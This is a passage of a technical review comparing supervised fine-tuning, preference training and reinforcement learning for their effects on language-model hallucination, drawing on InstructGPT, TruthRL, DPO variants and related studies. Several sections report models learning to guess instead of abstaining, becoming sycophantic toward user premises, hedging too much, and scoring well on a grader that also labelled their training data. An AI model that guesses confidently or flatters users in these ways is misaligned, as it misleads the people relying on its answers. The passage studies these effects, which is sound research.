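5. **RL arm.** Run GRPO on the same questions, with eight answers each and the checker's score as the reward. This arm and the checked SFT arm both receive 80,000 verdicts.
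6. **Training effort.** Give each arm the same maximum computing time and six trial settings. Choose the settings and the stopping point on separate validation questions. Add one short RL run with random rewards.
7. **Test.** Ask every model the same 3,000 new questions. A grader from a different developer compares the answers with reference answers that the checker never used. People who don't know which arm wrote an answer check several hundred verdicts per arm.
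8. **Results.** Report the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers, the average length and several tests of general ability. Include the starting model in every table.
9. **Repetition.** Train each arm with eight seeds, which makes 24 full runs for each starting point, a cost few academic groups can meet. If the spread between seeds is 3 points, the 95% interval is about ±3.6 points after allowing for the choice of prompts, and the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is about 80%.
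10. **Plan.** Before training, publish the main comparison (RL against checked SFT on the share of all questions answered wrongly) and the smallest difference that would matter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for their RL stage, so they had to report that one improvement of 9.1 points fell short of the target they had set.

If RL beats ordinary SFT but only matches checked SFT, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters, the benefit came from the checker, and a developer could get it without RL. If RL also beats checked SFT, then training repeatedly on the model's current answers, or lowering the probability of wrong ones, helps beyond what the checker adds. If both kinds of SFT do as well as RL, neither RL nor the checker's information made a difference, and the cheapest method is the sensible choice.

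## What happened to hallucination when models were trained on preferences?

The best-known evidence on preference training comes from InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built in 2022 without a three-arm design like this one. People have cited it to show both that RLHF reduces hallucination and that RLHF increases it.

The InstructGPT paper shows the result for SFT alone in a chart of labelers' ratings. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the numbers for such a comparison, combined across three model sizes.

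| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT (SFT and RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with information missing from the supplied text (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The favorable claim compares InstructGPT with the pretrained model, and the unfavorable one compares it with the SFT model, which added unsupported information less than half as often. Both read the top row correctly. The second row complicates the pessimistic reading, because there the SFT model did no better than GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored twice as high. (The paper gives InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 21%, while the announcement gives 17.2%. The SFT model is well below both.)

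### Why the SFT model did better on supplied texts

The gap between 7.8% and 17.2% is probably not due to chance. If the ratings were independent, about 95 per model would make a gap of this size statistically significant. But the relevant prompts (summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text) made up less than 9% of those used to train the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues had so little data that they pooled the three model sizes.

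The gap is harder to attribute to RLHF, because RL did not start from the SFT model in the chart. Ouyang and colleagues trained the charted model for 16 passes over the expert answers and chose the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest. They started RL from models trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The chart therefore compares a long SFT run with a short SFT run followed by RL, and it doesn't show how often the starting model hallucinated. RL might have raised the hallucination rate, or the 14 extra passes of SFT might have lowered it.

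The instructions to labelers are another possible cause. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for RLHF, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they rated the finished models. A summary with a useful but unsupported detail could therefore win a ranking during training and then count as a hallucination in the test.

Short answers may also have helped the SFT model, because each answer got a single yes-or-no rating and a short one had fewer chances to fail. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and suggested that it might be writing very short or degenerate text. They did not show that it did this on summaries, but such text would produce the same pattern.

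### TruthfulQA gives two answers

The paper's appendix breaks down the TruthfulQA results by prompt. The models wrote short answers to 817 questions, and other models were trained to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. These results are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The last column shows the version usually called InstructGPT, which continued some pretraining during RL.

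| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Plain questions: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Told to decline unless certain: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| Told to decline unless certain: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

On plain questions, almost half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, so it avoided many falsehoods by saying little. InstructGPT gave fewer false answers (28.8%, against 48.5% for the SFT model) and nearly all its true answers were informative, so RLHF looks better for both truthfulness and informativeness.

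The second prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this prompt, InstructGPT gave false answers to 39% of questions and the SFT model to 15%, although InstructGPT still gave more answers that were both true and informative. Oddly, InstructGPT was less truthful with this instruction than without it.

The RLHF model without mixed-in pretraining did not have this problem and gave false answers to under 6% of the questions. Both RLHF versions learned from the same preferences, so the 33-point difference between them must come from the pretraining text or from chance differences between the runs. Citing InstructGPT as evidence about preference rewards is therefore ambiguous without naming the version and the prompt. TruthfulQA also tests popular misconceptions more than invented facts, so even the favorable rows are only indirect evidence about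 hallucination.

### Which stage made smaller models less truthful?

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran a cleaner comparison of the stages. They used four small, old models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 100,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected reply.

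They trained each pretrained model with SFT on the preferred replies, then trained one copy of each with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model for PPO ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly. To measure truthfulness, they asked each model to pick the one true answer from four or five options in TruthfulQA.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25% between the pretrained models and the finished ones. This figure is probably relative, so a fall from 40% to 30% would count as 25%. The 31% improvement the paper reports on an ethics test is relative, since the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

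SFT caused most of the fall in truthfulness, although the paper's title attributes it to RLHF. Li and colleagues also report a negative effect from PPO and DPO, so preference training did not reverse the fall. A developer who already has the SFT model and is deciding whether to add RLHF can therefore expect a much smaller loss than 25%.

Another language model wrote the preferred replies, so SFT on them is close to the Alpaca case that worried Schulman, in which a small model copies answers that depend on knowledge it may not have. Another possible explanation is that SFT on chat conversations made these small models worse at choosing from a list of options, regardless of what they knew. Multiple-choice accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the test did not let the models abstain.

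InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA after preference training and these models got worse, but the studies used different model sizes and preference data. Ouyang and colleagues trained much larger models and told their labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, while the Anthropic dataset contains general judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example from that dataset, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and the preferred reply is to ask whether the user might be more interested in a kind of candy. That preference gives a model no information about which facts are right, and Li and colleagues list it among the examples likely to harm truthfulness.

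In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues also found causes of hallucination in both SFT and RL. They report that the usual sequence of the two does not make models more accurate and often leads to more false claims. One cause they identify is training on new or unfamiliar knowledge, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' experiments.

They also found that SFT on more factual answers does not necessarily produce a more factual model, because a correct answer can still contain facts the model has never learned. Their remedy uses separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions, so a detailed answer's helpfulness can't make up for its false details. Becker and colleagues tested only the SFT half of FLAME, training the model on its own unchecked answers.

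### What happens when the preferred answer is false?

If training on preferences does raise hallucination, the cause should be visible in the training pairs. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, looked for pairs in which the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was true. In their example, a rater prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra". Ordinary DPO then makes "Sydney" more likely relative to "Canberra", because its only signal is which answer the rater preferred.

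They took 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset with judgments from both people and models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. They then added hallucinated variants of correct answers and balanced the mixture, which left 45,000 pairs. Their method, factuality-aware DPO, then changes two things.

First, it swaps the two answers whenever the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so "Canberra" now wins. Pairs with two factual or two hallucinated answers stay as they were. Second, it changes the loss on pairs where only the winner is factual:

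$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here $m$ is how much more the trained model favors the winning answer over the losing one than the reference model does, measured as a difference of log-ratios. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the winner is factual and the loser is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 100, is a margin the model must exceed before the loss becomes small.

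The strength of the push on a pair is one minus the value of $\sigma$. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, ordinary DPO pushes with about 5% of its full strength once $m$ reaches 30, because the pair counts as nearly learned. With the margin, the push is still above 99%. Training therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after it has stopped separating answers that differ in style.

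Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven released chat models. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the table shows the share that scored below 5, which counted as hallucinations. For five of the models, they also ran ordinary DPO on the swapped pairs, without the margin.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Standard DPO on swapped pairs | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
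| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that it frequently makes models less factual. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the average rate across the seven models was 22% both before and after training. A large improvement in Qwen3-8B offset the five increases.

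Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that the test used about 500 prompts. Of the seven changes, only the rises in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B and the fall in Qwen3-8B are clearly larger than chance would explain at that sample size. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might confirm more changes, but repeated training runs could show that some are noise. The safest conclusion is that training on ordinary preferences had no consistent effect on factuality.

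The column for swapped pairs is more informative because it uses the same models and algorithm as standard DPO and changes only the order of some answers. The hallucination rate was lower than with standard DPO in all five models, and the increases over the starting model disappeared or shrank to almost nothing. This is good evidence that the content of the preferences matters and that DPO doesn't increase hallucination by itself.

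It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference data, because Chaduvula and colleagues balanced the dataset across combinations of factual and hallucinated answers. This may have made misordered pairs more common than usual. If so, standard DPO was at an unusual disadvantage, and swapping had more pairs to correct.

The full method did better still, but contrary to the paper's claim, it did not improve every model. Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after factuality-aware DPO than before any training. On Gemma-2-9B, swapping the pairs worked about as well without the margin as with it.

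A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training answers and scored the results, so the models learned to produce what this grader accepts. The fall from 7.2% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-14B therefore partly reflects the kind of co-evaluation that Chundru and Biswas described in their own DPO experiment. Chaduvula and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on a sample and found a fairly strong correlation of 0.8, but this doesn't show whether the grader misses more falsehoods after training than before.

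Another weakness of preference data is that some pairs contain two false answers, so the preference between them must reflect something other than truth. About 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs were of this kind. When Chaduvula and colleagues removed them, the hallucination rate rose in three models and fell in two, so these pairs made no consistent difference.

Earlier work had also used factuality to order the pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues cite FactTune, by Tian and colleagues, which ranks answers by factuality so that training penalizes the less factual ones, and Mask-DPO, which marks the hallucinated parts within an answer. These methods need more elaborate checking than a single label per answer. All of them replace some of the rater's judgment with a factual check, so their successes provide little evidence about what preferences do on their own.

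### SFT and DPO from the same starting model

In the same paper, Chaduvula and colleagues started from the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, trained separate models with SFT and DPO, and tested them on 500 TruthfulQA questions. The first column of results shows the share of questions on which the model favored the right option. The second shows how much the wording of a written answer overlaps with true reference answers.

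| Training | Right option | Overlap with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| SFT | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| SFT on factual answers only | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% | 31.8% |
| Factuality-aware DPO | 58.5% | 30.6% |
| Factual SFT, then standard DPO | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Factual SFT, then factuality-aware DPO | 56.1% | 31.8% |

SFT lowered the model's multiple-choice score by 13 points, and standard DPO lowered it by about 3. The difference between the two is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the drop from standard DPO could easily be chance. Chaduvula and colleagues take that 3-point drop as confirmation that preference training without factual supervision does harm, but 500 questions are too few to show this.

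Limiting SFT to factual answers recovered only 2 points. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that training on more factual answers does not necessarily make a model more factual. Standard DPO then improved the factual SFT model by 6 points. So standard DPO looks slightly harmful when applied to the chat model and helpful when applied after SFT, with the same kind of preferences in both cases.

The ranking is almost reversed in the last column, where factual SFT did best and factuality-aware DPO did worst. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the low overlap to more cautious and concise answers, and suggest that the SFT models added unnecessary detail. Their explanation is plausible, but word overlap is a poor measure of truth, because "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" share almost all their words. The multiple-choice score doesn't count invented claims either. The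 comparison shows that SFT can lower a model's score on one measure of truthfulness more than DPO does, but it doesn't show which of the two models would invent more claims.

The choice of starting models also limits the conclusion. All seven models in the paper were released chat models that their developers had already fine-tuned, so the tests of standard DPO measured the effect of a further round of preference training.

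### What do preferences reward when raters cannot check?

These results are easier to understand with a little arithmetic about a single pair. Suppose the model can answer the birthday prompt with "15 June", which is false, or "I don't know". The rater can't look up the date. Let $q$ be the share of raters who prefer "15 June". A reward model that fits the rankings exactly will score the false date higher by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. At the best possible solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of the false date against the abstention are then

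$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{15 June})}{\pi^*(\text{I don't know})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{15 June})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{I don't know})}\cdot\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. Say the reference model abstains 90% of the time and gives the false date 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the false date | How often the trained model gives it |
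|---|---|
| 25% | almost never |
| 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 75% | more than 99.9% |

A slight majority of raters favoring guesses turns a model that nearly always abstains into one that guesses almost half the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a default penalty of 0.02, which would make the exponent 50 instead of 10. The actual effect is smaller, because real training stops well before this optimum and a real reward model doesn't fully distinguish similar prompts. But the effect is in the same direction, which explains how mildly biased preferences can change behavior a lot.

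The table also shows why a reward model can be accurate on average and still encourage hallucination. Raters may almost always choose the true answer on questions they can check, such as the capital of Australia, but slightly prefer a confident answer on obscure questions, such as a little-known person's birthday. The reward model can learn both preferences because it can distinguish obscure questions from easy ones. Its accuracy over all pairs would look respectable, but training with it would make the language model less truthful on obscure questions even as it became more truthful on easy ones.

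Preferences can also favor hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. This is the case in the table where $q$ falls below 50% and the model learns to hedge on questions of that kind, even those it could answer.

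Rewarding humility doesn't necessarily remove false claims either. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that there was no clear answer and that hard scientific evidence was lacking. In between, it reported that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. The experts are invented. The answer has the tone of caution that labelers had been told to reward, wrapped around a hallucination. (The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.)

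Raters may also reward agreement with the user. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the share of stereotyped statements that models endorsed rose from under 40% to over 80%. They suggest that general preference data makes a model more likely to agree with whatever the user says. Most of the rise came from SFT on the preferred replies, so models can learn this tendency from the chosen examples before any reward is involved. A model with this tendency would also accept false premises, such as the one about socks.

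Raters who can't check facts can therefore teach a model how certain to sound and roughly which kinds of question to answer cautiously, but not which of two equally confident dates is right. If training on a preference dataset lowers hallucination, it does so mainly because the raters could check many of the answers or were told to prefer caution.

### How far DPO results apply to RL

Much of the recent evidence concerns DPO, which takes less compute than PPO. In theory, the two have the same best solution for the same preferences, so the calculation above holds for both. Li and colleagues offer some practical support. They trained PPO and DPO models from the same SFT checkpoints, and the two methods agreed on the direction of change for each of ethics, bias, truthfulness and privacy. The average error on the ethics test was 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. When a model trained with DPO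 on swapped pairs hallucinates less than one trained with DPO on the original pairs, it is reasonable to expect RL to benefit from the corrected preferences too.

DPO experiments reveal little about effects that depend on the model writing its own answers during training. For example, a preference pair might teach the model to prefer "I don't know" to "15 June". DPO lowers the probability of "15 June" relative to "I don't know", but if the model then starts to say "3 July", the dataset may contain no pair that mentions that date. Under RL, the model would produce "3 July" during training and the reward model would score it. A DPO experiment cannot test this, which is the main advantage Schulman claimed for RL.

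DPO also lacks one of RL's main risks. RL reinforces new falsehoods whenever they turn up in its samples and the reward model happens to score them highly, whereas DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers. If hallucination rises under DPO, that is reasonable evidence that RL on the same preferences could raise it too. But a fall under DPO is less reassuring, because RL could run into errors in the reward model that never appeared in the training pairs.

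## What happened when the reward was correctness or factuality?

Checking answers against known facts avoids relying on raters who can't look up a date. Since 2025, several groups have used such checks as the reward in RL, and their results depend heavily on the reward for saying "I don't know". When only correct answers were rewarded, models mostly stopped abstaining. When a wrong answer scored lower than an abstention, hallucination rates fell, often by half or more, mainly because the models answered fewer questions or made fewer claims.

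### When only correct answers earn a reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on unanswerable mathematics problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these by altering competition problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

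Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 solvable problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else, including a refusal, earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a set of word problems labeled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems before RL and 8% after. Refusals fell in all four models and on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. The researchers call this loss the "hallucination tax".

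They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. The table shows how often each model refused after each kind of RL. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary RL | UMWP, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary RL | SelfAware, with 10% unanswerable |
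|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The change worked well for the three larger models but hardly at all for the smallest, which needed a share of 30%. A share of 1% had little effect on any model. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, though it fell by as much as 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. With a share of 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

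It is less clear that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, as the paper claims. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem has no answer, and $p$ the chance that the model would solve it if it had one. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)\,p$, so refusing pays when

$$q > (1-q)\,p$$

A question about someone's birthday has a true answer, so $q$ is zero and guessing is still the better choice, however little the model knows. The reward teaches the model to spot questions that nobody can answer, rather than questions that it can't answer itself. All five tests with answerable questions were also on mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without any other test revealing the problem.

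Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already failed to refuse 70% of the UMWP problems before RL and failed to refuse 92% afterward, so the tax was 22 percentage points. A response counted as a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact words "I don't know", so a model that explained what was missing but wrote something else in the box counted as hallucinating. The experiment had no SFT arm, so it can't show whether SFT on the same problems would have reduced refusals as much.

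### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, get much of their ability from RL with correctness rewards. Li and Ng (2025) concluded in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that this training makes hallucination much more common. They compared six pairs of released models, each pairing an ordinary model with a reasoning model. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers for two of these pairs and for GPT-4o and o1, which they tested separately. HalluQA is a Chinese hallucination benchmark.

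| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

Four of the six reasoning models are "distilled", meaning DeepSeek trained them with SFT on R1's written reasoning. The largest falls in the table occurred in these models, so they are evidence about imitation, and if anything they support Schulman's warning about copying a stronger model. R1 went through several rounds of both SFT and RL, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning training increases hallucination.

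Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. In the HaluEval test, the model chooses which of two candidate answers is correct, so random guessing would score about 50%. The distilled model scored 11.6%, which is too low for ignorance to explain. It may have systematically chosen the false answers, or it may often have failed to state its choice in a form that the scoring program recognized.

Li and Ng offer a theoretical explanation as well. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and $g$ the update that a correct answer produces, a reward of 1 or 0 gives a variance of

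$$p\,(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

When $p$ is small, the noise in the update is large relative to the signal. The standard deviation is about 10 times the average update at $p=1\%$, but equal to it at $p=50\%$. They say the variance itself is extremely high when $p$ is small, but it shrinks with $p$. They also show that a model certain of a wrong answer receives no signal to change it, much like a GRPO group in which every birthday is wrong. These two results explain why RL can fail to correct an existing falsehood, but not why a model would invent more falsehoods than before.

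A third possible explanation for an increase in hallucination is that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find ones that earn a reward, and this variety makes false statements more likely. But the proof assumes a minimum level of variety instead of deriving it. A simpler explanation is that abstentions earn no reward, and the experiments with unanswerable problems support this directly.

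### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Their remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), therefore checks every sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for an answer $y$ with $N$ sentences is

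$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $z_j$ is sentence $j$. FSPO also changes how GRPO distributes the credit. If an answer has an advantage of −0.4 but one of its sentences is supported, the words in that sentence get +0.4 instead. A contradicted sentence in a successful answer likewise gets a negative advantage.

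One research team trained three small models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The Qwen2.5-7B base model improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and its mathematics scores rose too.

Much of that gain could come from doing any RL, so the more useful comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data. FSPO scored higher on HaluEval throughout training, and it also beat a version that added the factual score without changing the credit for individual sentences. FSPO and GRPO gave answers of about the same length, so FSPO's lead didn't come from saying less. The comparison shows that checking the steps worked better than rewarding the final answer, but it used only one base model. HaluEval also measures whether a model can recognize a false answer, so the result doesn't show whether the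 model would invent fewer facts in its own writing. Li and Ng did not include an SFT arm for comparison.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than an abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the abstention threshold in *TruthRL*. They trained the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. One arm used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. GRPO measures each reward against the rest of its group, so these rewards have the same effect as 1 and 0. The TruthRL arm differed only in giving abstentions a reward of 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model has a better than even chance of being right.

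The paper also tests three SFT methods. Ordinary SFT trains on the correct answers. R-Tuning first samples 256 answers to each question and replaces the target with "I don't know" if all of them are wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the same rule but trains on the model's own reasoning. It chooses a sample that ends in the correct answer or, for questions the model never answered correctly, in "I don't know".

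The table averages four question sets, with no documents supplied. The last two columns follow from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama, ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
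| Llama, RFT | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 64% |
| Llama, RL for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen, ordinary SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Qwen, RFT | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% | 67% |
| Qwen, RL for correct answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
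| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

RL that rewarded only correct answers raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 or 10 percentage points in both models, and the models almost stopped abstaining. The error rate on the questions they attempted hardly changed, so they hallucinated more because they answered questions they used to decline. Ordinary SFT also increased hallucination, and it did worse than RL on every measure.

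With the three-valued reward, Llama's share of wrong answers fell by 33 percentage points and its share of abstentions rose by 34. Its share of right answers fell slightly, so training had not increased its knowledge. The share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from 62% to 40%, which shows that it abstained more often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. R-Tuning made Llama abstain almost as often but did not reduce that share, so by this measure its abstentions were no better than declining questions at random.

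When the models could read retrieved documents, training increased correct answers somewhat. Llama's average accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4% under TruthRL, while its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Most of that fall still came from the model declining to answer, but it had also become better at finding answers in the documents.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents provided.

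| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model's behavior changed in the predicted direction each time. Wei and colleagues prefer the middle setting because it scores highest when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points, as it might in medicine, the setting in the bottom row would score best.

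The choice of judge model probably doesn't explain these results. With three judge models from different developers, TruthRL's hallucination rate on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%, while the rate for ordinary supervised fine-tuning ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

### Did SFT get a fair chance against TruthRL?

R-Tuning and RFT come close to the checked SFT arm that a fair comparison needs, because they use checks on the model's own answers. Their weakness is the rule for deciding what the model knows. A single correct answer among 256 is enough for a question to count as known. A model guessing evenly among 365 birthdays would hit the right one at least once in 256 tries with a probability of

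$$1-\left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{256} \approx 50\%$$

About half of such questions would then train the model to give a date it could only have guessed. TruthRL's reward discourages answers with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the two methods had very different standards of caution. A fairer SFT arm would use "I don't know" whenever fewer than half of the samples were correct. The researchers already had the samples, so this would need no new information.

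A second problem with ordinary SFT and R-Tuning is that they seem to have trained the models to answer without reasoning first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model solved 83.0%. It solved only 16.3% after ordinary SFT, and after R-Tuning it declined to answer 91.3%. After RFT, which trains on reasoning, it still solved 79.5%, so RFT is the better baseline. RFT also reduced Qwen's hallucination rate by 13 points without losing correct answers, but it did not reduce Llama's.

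Another of the paper's experiments bears on whether RL has an advantage of its own. Wei and colleagues used the 256 samples to reward abstention on unknown questions during RL. Adding this to the correct-only reward lowered Llama's average hallucination rate with documents from 47.7% to 38.3%, still far above TruthRL's 18.8%, but adding it to the three-valued reward made no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest the labels went out of date as the model changed. That explanation would favor RL, which keeps collecting new verdicts, but the lenient rule for "known" questions could explain the same result.

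### Rewarding an answer only if nothing in it is false

Long answers are harder to reward than short ones because they mix true and false claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which scores the answer as a whole. A checking model, Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with web pages collected in advance. The answer earns 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

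An abstention contradicts nothing, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer. Only the drift penalty discourages the model from abstaining on everything. The optimal solution of the RL objective gives each answer its probability under the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the right birthday 1% of the time, abstains 1% of the time and is otherwise wrong. With a small $\beta$, the wrong dates almost disappear, and the model gives the right date about half the time and abstains the other half. But it can learn the right date only for birthdays in the training data, so for other birthdays it is more useful to learn to abstain.

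Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training two reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and 4B. For SFT, the starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained on the one with the highest VeriScore, here the share of claims that the documents support. For DPO, they used pairs of answers with a large gap in that score. One RL arm used VeriScore as the reward, an idea from another 2025 paper. That paper, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combines SFT and DPO with RL. Another RL arm used a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward. The table shows the share of false claims in long answers and of wrong answers to short questions.

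| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 4B, long | 4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| SFT on the best of eight answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| RL, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| RL, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

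RL with a general quality rating as the reward made both models' long answers slightly less factual. With the binary reward, the 8B model's hallucination rate fell by 24 percentage points on long answers and 33 on short ones.

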